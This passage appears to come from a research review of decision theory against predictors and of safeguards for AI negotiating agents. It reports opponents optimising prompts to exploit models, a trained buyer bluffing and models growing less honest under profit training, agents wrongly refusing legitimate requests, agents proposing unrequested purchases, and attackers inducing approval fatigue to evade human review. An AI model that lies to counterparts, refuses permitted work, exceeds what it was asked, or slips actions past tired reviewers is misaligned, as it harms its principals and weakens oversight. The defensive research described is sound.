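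Sometimes both sides do better when simulating the AI takes moderate effort than when the AI is fully open or fully secret. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game that would be unfair to the simulator if it never simulated the AI and unfair to the AI if it always did. Both can refuse to play, so they do business only if simulation takes some effort but not a prohibitive amount. Operators have no quick general test for which kind of game their agent is in, because both papers on simulation prove that working out whether simulation would help is computationally hard in general. The 2023 paper does give a fast method for most games in which the simulator can predict the AI's exact action with little effort.

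## Does choosing a policy in advance protect an agent?

An agent that cannot hide its behaviour or randomise can still take the predictor into account when choosing how to respond. An agent that uses policy selection follows whichever response rule does best on average across all the messages that rule would attract.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the average as

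EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) · *U*(*E*)

Here *f* is a rule that assigns one response to each possible message. *E* is one way events could turn out, *U*(*E*) is how good that would be for the agent, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent follows *f*. The agent finds the rule with the highest average *U*(*E*), weighted by *M*(*f*, *E*), and gives the response that rule assigns to the message it received. The calculation is the same whichever message comes, so the agent needs to do it only once.

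An agent can adopt a policy of ignoring every message and refusing every offer, and it loses nothing by doing so if the adversary can influence it only through messages and offers. The best policy must do at least as well on average, however accurate the predictor is. Choosing a policy in advance therefore protects an agent from this kind of exploitation, provided that the agent's probabilities are right. Those probabilities have to reflect how a predictor would treat each policy, and critics doubt that anyone can say how to work that out.

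### Updateless and functional decision theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) asks readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The world is like a large program that runs this algorithm at certain points. A predictor that runs a copy of the algorithm gets the same answer as the AI. The algorithm should therefore give the answer that makes the whole program turn out best, including the parts where a predictor runs it.

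Dai's example is a puzzle called Counterfactual Mugging. An AI has $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the AI for the $100. If it lands tails, she gives the AI $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid her after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying can't bring the AI anything, so EDT and CDT agents refuse. Dai's AI pays, because an AI whose rule is to pay ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, for an average of $5,050, while one that refuses always has $100.

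People call the theory *updateless* because the agent still considers possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Even when it knows the coin landed heads, it gives tails half the weight.

Functional decision theory (FDT), the proposal of Yudkowsky and Soares, reaches similar conclusions by changing one part of CDT. In their notation,

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximises E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)]

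*P* stands for the agent's beliefs, *G* for its map of what depends on what, *x* for its observations and *V* for the value of the outcome. The "do" means that the agent imagines setting something to a chosen value and changing only what depends on it. A CDT agent imagines setting its physical act, so only the effects of the act change. An FDT agent imagines setting the *output of its decision procedure*, so anything else that depends on that output changes too, including an accurate prediction made yesterday. Things that merely correlate with the act stay the same.

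The two theories also treat observations differently. A CDT agent that has received a letter considers only situations in which the letter came. An FDT agent asks what would happen if its procedure responded differently to that letter, and it might conclude that nobody would have sent it.

### The termite letter and the two boxes

FDT and updateless agents both refuse to pay when they get the termite letter, because a policy of paying loses more on average than refusing. This is true however accurate the sender is, because the sender's forecast doesn't affect whether there are termites.

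A CDT agent also refuses to pay, but it disagrees with an FDT agent about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a homeowner has refused, and her house has termites. If she follows CDT, she thinks that paying would have left her with the letter, the termites and $1,000 less, which would mean that a perfect predictor had made a mistake. If she follows FDT, she thinks that if she had been going to pay, the letter would never have come, but the house would still have had termites.

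This difference matters when a seller offers the two boxes. When an FDT buyer considers his procedure outputting "buy box 1", he also supposes that the seller has probably predicted this and left box 1 empty, so he values the box at 75 cents, less than its $1 price. The same goes for box 2, so he buys neither and has no reason to pay 20 cents to call off the sale. If he had a coin whose result the seller couldn't predict, and she didn't leave the boxes empty for buyers who toss coins, his best policy would be to toss it.

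A buyer who compares policies can still be exploited if he evaluates them as CDT does. On the day of the sale, he would hold the seller's prediction fixed when comparing "always buy" with "never buy", so he would buy. Soares and Fallenstein therefore treat updateless decision theory as combining two ideas: the agent chooses a whole policy, and it recognises that accurate copies of its algorithm will choose the same one.

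### When the best policy is to pay

Policy selection doesn't always recommend refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with Mechanical Blackmail, which works like Counterfactual Blackmail but with different sums. The blackmailer demands $1,000, and the threatened damage would cost the blackmailer and the agent $1,000,000 each.

An agent that always pays will always receive the demand and lose $1,000. An agent that always refuses receives it only when the blackmailer makes a mistake, but each mistake costs the agent $1,000,000.

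| Chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay | Average loss from always refusing | Average loss from always paying | What FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | refuse |
| 0.10% | $1,000 | $1,000 | either |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | pay |

The paper prints the last error rate as 0.011%, evidently a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average.

On these assumptions, the agent should refuse if the error rate is lower than the demand divided by the damage. In Counterfactual Blackmail, where the demand is $100 million and the damage $150 million, it should refuse unless the researcher wrongly targets more than two-thirds of refusers. But a blackmailer who asked for $100 to prevent $1,000,000 of damage would get the money if her error rate was above 0.01%.

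So a blackmailer can profit from being slightly careless. But if she is careless only because this makes FDT agents pay, their policy also affects her error rate, and refusing may be the better policy. The table doesn't cover this case because it treats her error rate as given.

### Is it rational to refuse a demand that has already come?

At an error rate of 0.09%, an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the demand, and loses $1,000,000 that it could have saved for $1,000. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that advice to refuse in such cases is insane. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is extremely reliable at predicting who will pay. The victim is certain never to face such a situation again. Schwarz says the victim should obviously pay, since it is too late to avoid the blackmail. He concedes that neither side can prove its view from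 neutral premises.

The threshold limits this disagreement to blackmailers who very rarely target refusers by mistake. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. If she wrongly targets one in a thousand, the agent pays, as Schwarz would.

Schwarz also questions the claim that FDT agents do better. Among agents that have received a demand, those that pay do far better than those that refuse. FDT agents do better only if the comparison also counts the demands they never receive. Schwarz accepts that an engineer should count these when deciding what kind of agent to build, but he denies that this settles which act is rational. Someone designing a program can leave the question of rationality to philosophers, because their money depends on what kind of agent they build.

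Schwarz thinks that even an engineer has an alternative to FDT, which is to change what a CDT agent wants. An agent with enough pride would rather suffer the damage than give in, so blackmailers would leave it alone. This could work against threats, but the designer would have to set the level of pride carefully, or the agent would refuse even when the error rate made paying the better policy. Pride wouldn't obviously stop a CDT buyer from buying a box, because the seller isn't threatening him. Schwarz says that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem but that such situations practically never arise. His claim that they are so rare is less reassuring for software that other people can copy and run.

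In another of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them and be miserable. A commenter replied that the story contradicts itself if every generation reasons this way. Schwarz answered that the father's choice only has to match the son's with high probability, and that he saw no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. This differs greatly from advising someone to be the kind of agent that others leave alone, because the man's disposition had no effect on his father.

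Other defenders of FDT reply that an agent that receives a blackmail demand can't be sure it is the real agent, because it might be the simulated version in the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz says he is certain that he is real. But *When to take one box, when to take two* argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts, and that on some views of consciousness the simulated person couldn't tell that he was simulated. Then even CDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the simulated person's choice *causes* the predictor to fill the opaque box. This gives a CDT agent a reason to act like an FDT agent if the predictor runs a detailed simulation, but not if a blackmailer relies on old e-mails.

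### How to imagine a different answer

A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so if it outputs "refuse" in some situation, it is as impossible for it to output "pay" there as for 2 plus 2 to equal 5. Yet an FDT agent has to imagine what would follow if it did. Schwarz objects that in mathematics anything follows from a false assumption, so it would follow both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. He adds that if the agent imagines its procedure giving a different answer to one problem, it is unclear whether it may assume that the answers to all other problems stay the same.

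Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They reply that mathematicians often reason about what would follow from an unproved claim. An FDT agent also only needs to work out how the prediction would differ if its own output did. In their formula, they avoid the difficulty by assuming that the agent already has a correct map, *G*, of what depends on its output. Soares and Fallenstein likewise say that no fully satisfactory account of such reasoning exists.

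Some predictors make the question easy. If the seller runs an exact copy of the buyer's program on the same input, a different output from the buyer means a different output from the copy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests a program on a version of Newcomb's problem where the link is equally explicit. The program chooses a probability *p* of taking one box, and a predictor with accuracy *α* forecasts one box with probability

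*p*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*)

At an accuracy of 50%, the two forecasts are equally likely whatever the value of *p*, and at 100% the forecast probability equals *p*. With full information about the rewards, the program consistently found the best policy, which was to take one box when the accuracy was above about 55% and both boxes when it was below. There is no similar formula for a person who guesses what an agent will do from its reputation.

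Another approach replaces the impossible supposition with ordinary evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) links an agent's beliefs about its own policy to its beliefs about similar agents, so considering an act changes what the agent expects them to do. The paper presents this as capturing some of FDT's main ideas without its most problematic element. But it also describes the framework as a form of EDT that evaluates single acts, and such an agent might well pay when it gets the termite letter, unless something else in the framework prevents it.

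### Whose probabilities?

An agent that chooses a policy in advance picks the one that looks best according to its *prior*, its beliefs before it observes anything, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains. If the prior is wrong, the policy may be too, and an adversary can exploit this.

Suppose a stranger tells the story from Counterfactual Mugging and asks for $100. Let *t* be the prior probability that he is an honest predictor who really tossed a coin, and suppose that otherwise he is a liar who always claims it landed heads. Compared with refusing, a policy of paying then gains

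*t* · (½ · $10,000 − ½ · $100) − (1 − *t*) · $100 = $5,050*t* − $100

This is positive if *t* is above about 2%. A liar who knows that an updateless agent has such a trusting prior can therefore collect $100 without tossing a coin or predicting anything. EDT and CDT agents would keep their money, because once they hear that the coin landed heads, they have nothing to gain by paying.

The agent can still learn from experience, because its policy can prescribe different responses to different evidence, such as refusing strangers once several have turned out to be liars. Dai illustrates this with an AI that must predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn containing five red and five white ones. The best policy bases each prediction on the balls that remain, as an ordinary agent that updated its beliefs would. But the prior still determines how much evidence the agent needs before it stops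 paying, and it may pay the first few liars.

### Could a CDT agent bind itself instead?

A CDT agent that foresees a demand would commit itself to refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this doesn't remove the need for a new theory, because making commitments takes foresight and sometimes money. An FDT agent gets the same benefit without committing in advance, by acting the way it would have committed itself to act.

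Soares and Fallenstein have a stronger reply. In their Retro Blackmail case, the researcher with the virus obtains the agent's original source code, and the agent then has a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. If the researcher can see from the original code that the agent will rewrite itself to refuse, he will leave it alone. But a CDT agent treats the researcher's forecast as something its choice can no longer affect. If the forecast is that it will pay, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and paying $100 million will be better than losing $150 million. So the agent doesn't rewrite itself. It might even pay up to $49 million to avoid a change that would make it refuse.

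A CDT agent can thus protect itself only against predictions that its commitment could still influence. It needs no commitment to resist the termite letter, because it refuses anyway. A CDT buyer that heard about the two boxes early enough would commit to buying neither, but if the seller already had a copy of its code, the buyer would see no point in committing. This is less of a problem for the agent's owner, who can install a rule to refuse before anyone can copy the agent.

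*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating the whole subject as a matter of commitment. On this view, an agent that refuses a demand is cooperating with its past self, and needn't believe that its refusal affects an earlier prediction. This makes the advice less strange. It also resolves part of the disagreement with Schwarz, because someone could agree that paying is the better act now and still think there is a reason to keep to the policy.

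### Would the predictor notice a change of policy?

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks what would happen if a policymaker could change how people decide, for example through education. In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on what the predictor looks at.

Suppose the predictor goes by age, sex and education. She may be very accurate, because people with different backgrounds tend to reason differently. But if a teacher persuades one man to start taking only the opaque box, his background and her prediction stay the same, so he just gives up $1,000. If she instead studies his eye movements, body language or brain activity, she may detect his new way of thinking and fill the box.

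Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a "both boxes" prediction would rise if people followed CDT instead of EDT. If the transparent box contains *x* and the opaque one may contain *z*, Sjölander shows that CDT earns more on average when

Δ < *x*/*z*

For $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.1%, so taking one box pays if the predictor can detect the change even slightly. The result assumes that people have accurate beliefs and that the predictor treats any two theories alike if they recommend the same act. Under these assumptions, it also applies to FDT, which takes one box as EDT does. Δ can't be inferred from a predictor's record alone, because she could be right 99% of the time by relying on background information.

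A predictor that runs an agent's current code will detect any relevant change to it. A predictor that relies on transcripts of last year's version won't, so it may lead a blackmailer to threaten an agent that no longer pays. Until the blackmailer learns of the change, the agent suffers the full damage when it refuses. The agent loses nothing by refusing to pay in response to the termite letter or to buy either of the two boxes, even if the sender or seller hasn't yet learned of the change.

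### How language models answer these problems

In 2024, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of questions, now known as DTBench, about problems like Newcomb's. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about which theory's advice a model prefers. Random guessing would get 40% of the 407 right. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which uses the questions to measure how similarly two models reason, includes among its examples a question about whether Alice, who is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy and wear a sleep mask.

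*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal study from early 2026, summarises the main result from 2024: models that were better at decision theory, and more capable in general, were more likely to take one box. It tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and all took one box. Every model that answered the Smoking Lesion problem chose to smoke. FDT recommends taking one box and smoking, while CDT recommends taking both boxes and simple EDT recommends not smoking.

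The models may have been repeating familiar answers instead of applying a theory. When the study cut the $1,000,000 prize to $1,001, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box is then worth $990.99 on average and taking both is worth $1,010.01, so EDT and FDT also recommend switching. Taking one box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok calculated both averages correctly but still took one box.

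Later models endorse FDT by name. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 answers. The study also shows that training can change such preferences. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two copies that cooperated got 1 point each, and two that defected got nothing. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

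The researchers scored each answer against the others in a group of 16. If a share *c* of the group cooperated, a cooperator earned about 2*c* − 1 points on average and a defector about 2*c*. Defecting therefore always scored about a point more than cooperating, although a group of cooperators did better than a group of defectors. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct theory. On the 130 preference questions, 24 of its answers switched from EDT's advice to CDT's and two switched the other way. Developers who train models against each other could make them favour CDT without intending to, though nobody has measured the size of this effect in ordinary training.

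None of these tests had a model face a predictor that stood to profit from its answer. A model's stated theory may be a poor guide to how it would respond to such a predictor. ChatGPT 5.2 chose one box in the informal study, but GPT-5.2 accepted losing splits in most of its ultimatum games against the opponent from the profit-driven search.

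## Which practical safeguards work, and what do they cost?

A business that runs an agent on a commercial model can change the prompt, train its own model, or put other software between the agent and the money, but it can't choose the commercial model's decision theory. Surrogate goals deflect real threats, and low swap regret protects a learner from a seller's shifting prices. Neither would stop a language model from accepting a ruinous split after reading a false notice.

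### Rules drawn from past losses

Wang and colleagues used their profit-driven attacks to build a defence. They collected the games in which the optimised opponent did the most damage. In three of the four game types, these were the games where the target finished below zero, and in the auction, those where the opponent gained at least 25. The target model read the transcripts and summarised its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules. They then added the list to the start of the target's prompt and had the target play the same opponent again. The table shows the results for ultimatum bargaining, where refusing every offer gives zero.

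| Target | Average surplus without the rules | Average surplus with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.45 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.25 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.1 | 9.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.4 | 5.7 |

All six models went from a loss to a gain. Average results in the trade and the joint project also rose above zero, and the opponent no longer gained 25 or more in any auction.

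The rules stopped the targets' losses, but the targets still bargained badly, since an even split of the 40-point gain would have given them 20 points. GPT-5.2's results varied so little that it must have reached a deal in nearly every game, usually for about 39 points out of 100. That left the opponent with roughly 30 points of the gain when it used the optimised prompt, compared with about 20 when it used its plain prompt.

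A new search might also find messages that the rules don't cover. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that the protected targets did well against newly optimised opponents in most cases, but a minority needed further rounds of attack and repair. They give no figures for this, and they didn't test whether the rules made the models turn down good offers from honest opponents.

The method needs only some transcripts of losing conversations and a little space in the prompt. But someone has to know which conversations lost money, which is easy in a game with a score and harder in a shop whose agent quotes prices without checking costs.

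### Training a buyer to hold out

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, changed the model itself. They trained a buyer, Qwen3-30B, to haggle over 802 products against an untrained copy of the same model. For a buyer with budget *B*, a seller with cost *C* and an agreed price *P*, the reward was

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

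The buyer received a reward of zero for walking away and −1 for offering more than its budget, which also ended the negotiation. In some negotiations the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, so the buyer could do no better than leave.

During training, the buyer first learned to open with very low offers, which made many sellers walk away. Later it learned to open low and keep the seller talking. On 128 new products, it offered more than its budget in 0.1% of negotiations, down from 10.35% before training. When it reached a deal, it kept 84% of the possible gain, up from 24%, compared with 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

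Liu and colleagues then told the sellers to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse nearly everything. The table shows the average reward.

| Seller's behaviour | Buyer before training | Buyer after training | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Begging | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | −0.16 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Unyielding | −0.37 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

A negative average means that the buyer broke its budget or the required format often enough to outweigh its good deals. GPT-5.4 gained nothing from the unyielding seller and lost almost nothing, which is reasonable against a seller that refuses nearly every offer. The test shows resistance to pressure from difficult sellers, but none of them had practised on the buyer, so it doesn't show how the buyer would do against an optimised opponent.

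A buyer that holds out for a better price loses some deals. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer closed 75.0% of the deals that could have suited both sides, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 91.4%. The trained buyer's better prices more than made up for the lost deals.

The training also taught the buyer to bluff. In one negotiation it had a budget of $56, opened at $10, later offered $30, saying "I can go no higher," and got the item at that price. Qwen3-8B also became less honest when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained it to make a profit on groceries. An owner who wants a truthful agent would have to reward honesty as well as a good price.

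### Training an agent to keep secrets

In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to protect their principal, the person or company they act for. The team wrote about 10,300 training and test cases, covering tasks such as renting a flat, disputing a bill and choosing an investment.

Some cases tested whether the agent gave away private facts that the other side could use, such as a deadline or a maximum price. In training, a second model tried to infer those facts from each reply. A judge scored how much that model recovered (*L*) and how far the reply advanced the task (*U*), and the agent's reward was *U* − 0.5*L*. In the other cases, the agent chose among three options after reading a mix of sound evidence and manipulative text. It earned the full reward only if it chose correctly and gave reasons that the sound evidence supported.

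| Model | Private information recovered from a reply | Correct decisions despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% → 19.0% | 53.7% → 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% → 5.6% | 58.6% → 71.3% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% → 13.0% | 51.6% → 80.5% |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 19.3% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without this training | 11.3% | 87.9% |

The small models' scores for advancing the task also rose, so they didn't achieve this by refusing to talk. They didn't switch to lying either. In samples of 500 replies from each model, at most 3.1% contained a false or misleading statement, and the rates were similar before and after training.

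Two of the models also faced a new opponent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and kept 82.5% and 86.5% of their improvement in secrecy. But the test measured leaks one reply at a time, and a customer can keep asking. The manipulative texts in the test also came from the same families as those in training, so the results don't show how the models would handle a new kind of trick. The trained models still did worse on manipulation than the larger models without special training.

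An agent can also be too secretive. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models that each acted for one person while talking to another. Nine failed in fewer than 20% of cases, but three failed in more than half, mainly because they refused legitimate requests (67% of cases) rather than because they leaked secrets (3%). An agent might, for example, refuse to summarise its principal's own notes for them.

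Li and Shi tried two safeguards, a prompt with seven rules and training smaller models on a larger model's answers. Each reduced one kind of failure, leaks or wrongful refusals, but increased the other. They concluded that this trade-off is probably a structural limit. Huang, Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B model that did better on the same test. Its wrongful refusals fell from 41.7% to 11.1% and its leaks from 12.0% to 10.2%, so the trade-off may be less rigid than Li and Shi thought.

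Secrecy can also prevent better deals. In one example from Erdogan and colleagues, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 swapped two resources and achieved half the possible gain when each knew only its own values. They achieved all of it when each also knew which resource the other preferred, and 75% when they knew each other's exact values. Erdogan and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the point, and some models did best with exact values. GPT-6 Luna's total gains rose from 68.9% to 79.0% of the maximum when its agents learned exact values instead of preferences. An owner could reasonably let an agent reveal what it wants most while keeping its limits private, but should test this on the model in use.

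### A check outside the model

Software outside the model can compare each proposed deal with the owner's reservation value and block any deal that falls below it. In the ultimatum game, it would block every split that gave the target less than 30 points. When GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 points, this block would have left it with zero instead of −25. The false notices about swapped shares wouldn't matter, because the check uses only the formal offer, not the conversation.

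If the owner knows the reservation value, this check costs nothing in honest trade because it blocks only deals that are worse than refusing. The software check that stopped Claude Sonnet 5's losing deals worked the same way.

The check doesn't make the agent a better negotiator. An opponent who knows about it can offer exactly 30 points and keep the whole gain of 40. The owner could raise the threshold to 40, which would guarantee a surplus of at least 10 from every deal. But the agent would then lose deals with honest partners who could offer only 35. It makes more sense to leave the threshold at the reservation value and use rules or training to improve the bargaining.

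Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for weaker models and think lighter monitoring is enough for stronger ones. But the optimised opponent caused losses even for GPT-5.2, one of the strongest models they tested. The check takes few resources to run, so there is a good case for using it with every model.

The harder part is finding the right threshold. In 29 of the 138 losing contracts that Liang and Xu examined, sellers accepted less than their costs, which a program can detect by subtraction. In the other 109, buyers paid more than the goods were likely to earn. Detecting those losses requires a forecast of demand, so the check's reliability depends on the forecast's accuracy.

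A spending check should limit an agent to the buyer's reservation value, the most the buyer should pay given the alternatives, rather than to the buyer's budget. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) describes simulated sales in which some buying agents stayed within their budgets but paid more than the listed retail price, after sellers learned the budget and aimed their offers at it. If a buyer has $1,000 to spend on a phone that other shops sell for $700, the check should block any price above $700.

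### When the other side supplies the value

Suppose a seller asks $60 for a watch worth $80 to the buyer if genuine and $35 if fake. A check that relies on the seller's description compares $60 with $80 and allows the sale, so the buyer loses $25 if the watch is fake. Assuming that every watch is fake would block the honest sales too. A customer service agent has the same problem when a refund depends on the customer's story.

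Whether to trust such offers depends on how many are honest. Let *h* be that share. Each honest deal brings the buyer $20 and each exploitative one costs $25, so accepting everything earns an average of

20*h* − 25(1 − *h*) = 45*h* − 25

Refusing every offer earns zero, so accepting every offer is better when *h*, the share of offers that are honest, is above 25/45, or about 56%. If 90% of offers are honest, a buyer who refuses them all gives up an average of $15.50 per offer. If only half are honest, a buyer who accepts them all loses an average of $2.50 per offer. The same calculation applies to an ultimatum player who receives only even splits, which gain 20, and 95–5 splits, which lose 25.

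A filter that tries to separate honest offers from exploitative ones can also cost more than it saves. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of honest offers and lets through 10% of exploitative ones. When 90% of offers are honest, a buyer using the filter earns $15.95 per offer, only 45 cents more than by accepting everything. Once more than about 92% are honest, the buyer does better without the filter, because it loses more on rejected honest offers than it saves by blocking exploitative ones. But an agent known for accepting everything may attract more dishonest offers, so its owner can't assume that the share of honest offers will stay the same.

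### Making false claims expensive

A market can also use deposits to make sellers pay for lying, as the simulated market of Lei and colleagues did. Lying earned a seller there $2 more than an honest sale of a good item, so with a deposit of *D* dollars, lying stops being profitable when buyers challenge more than 2/*D* of false claims. That threshold is 25% for the $8 deposit in the experiment and 10% for a $20 one. A challenge costs $1, so a buyer who cares only about money will challenge a claim if the chance that it is false is above 1/*D*, which is 12.5% for the $8 deposit and 5% for the $20 one. Larger deposits therefore deter more lying with fewer challenges, but honest sellers have to tie up more money and lose more if the market wrongly rules against them.

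Deposits work only for claims that someone can check later. The market's operator can inspect a watch, but would struggle to determine whether a seller really had another customer waiting.

### Limiting the number of attempts

An adversary that finds effective messages by trial and error needs many trials. In Microsoft's bargaining experiment, unusual tactics got GPT-5.1 to sell at a loss in 0.5% of games. If each attempt independently has that chance of success, a customer who gets five attempts has about a 2.5% chance (1 − 0.995⁵) of succeeding at least once. With 100 attempts, the chance is about 39%. A limit of a few conversations per customer would therefore have blocked most such attacks with little inconvenience to ordinary customers.

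The shop's five-attempt limit offers much less protection if the adversary can open new accounts, or can practise on the same commercial model elsewhere and save the five attempts for its best messages.

Operators can also limit the length of each conversation. In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026), agents negotiated with a deliberately obstructive gatekeeper. Fixed stopping rules, rather than the model's judgement, limited the cost of unproductive conversations. One rule ended a repetitive exchange at the fourth turn, and another ended a deadlock at the third message.

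If the limit is too tight, the agent will lose good deals. The strongest models Liang and Xu tested took an average of 3.25 rounds to agree and achieved 98.9% of the possible gain, while the weakest took 2.75 rounds and achieved 91.0%. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, it held out longer than GPT-5-mini did in the opposite role, and earned an average of $931 instead of $680.

### Asking a person to approve

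A person can judge some claims that software can't, but people approve many actions they shouldn't. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. About a third approved a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had asked for, and about a third approved $12 of travel insurance. They also blocked about 6% of the actions the task required.

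Other participants first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They set 81% of their rules to "ask me", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. A third group used a model that approved some actions itself and referred the rest to the user. The model referred all seven unrequested actions, but people still approved 46% of them.

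Nobody in this experiment was trying to deceive the reviewers, so a persuasive adversary might do better. Participants who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 deals would take more than two hours, and the reviewer would probably become less careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of fatigue, rather than a study of people, to compare a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds. The busier reviewer sees more but can give worse protection, because by the 300th routine request they are likely to approve a malicious one without reading it.

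*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents that work with people's files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request for approval didn't make clear what the action would do.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core weakness of human oversight, and Microsoft argues that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. The report also cites Google DeepMind researchers who expect attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately, or to mislead reviewers with harmless-looking summaries. An adversary could send dozens of fair offers before an exploitative one. An operator can make this harder by letting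 software handle deals of known value, and by showing the reviewer the formal terms and the possible loss in money instead of the agent's summary.
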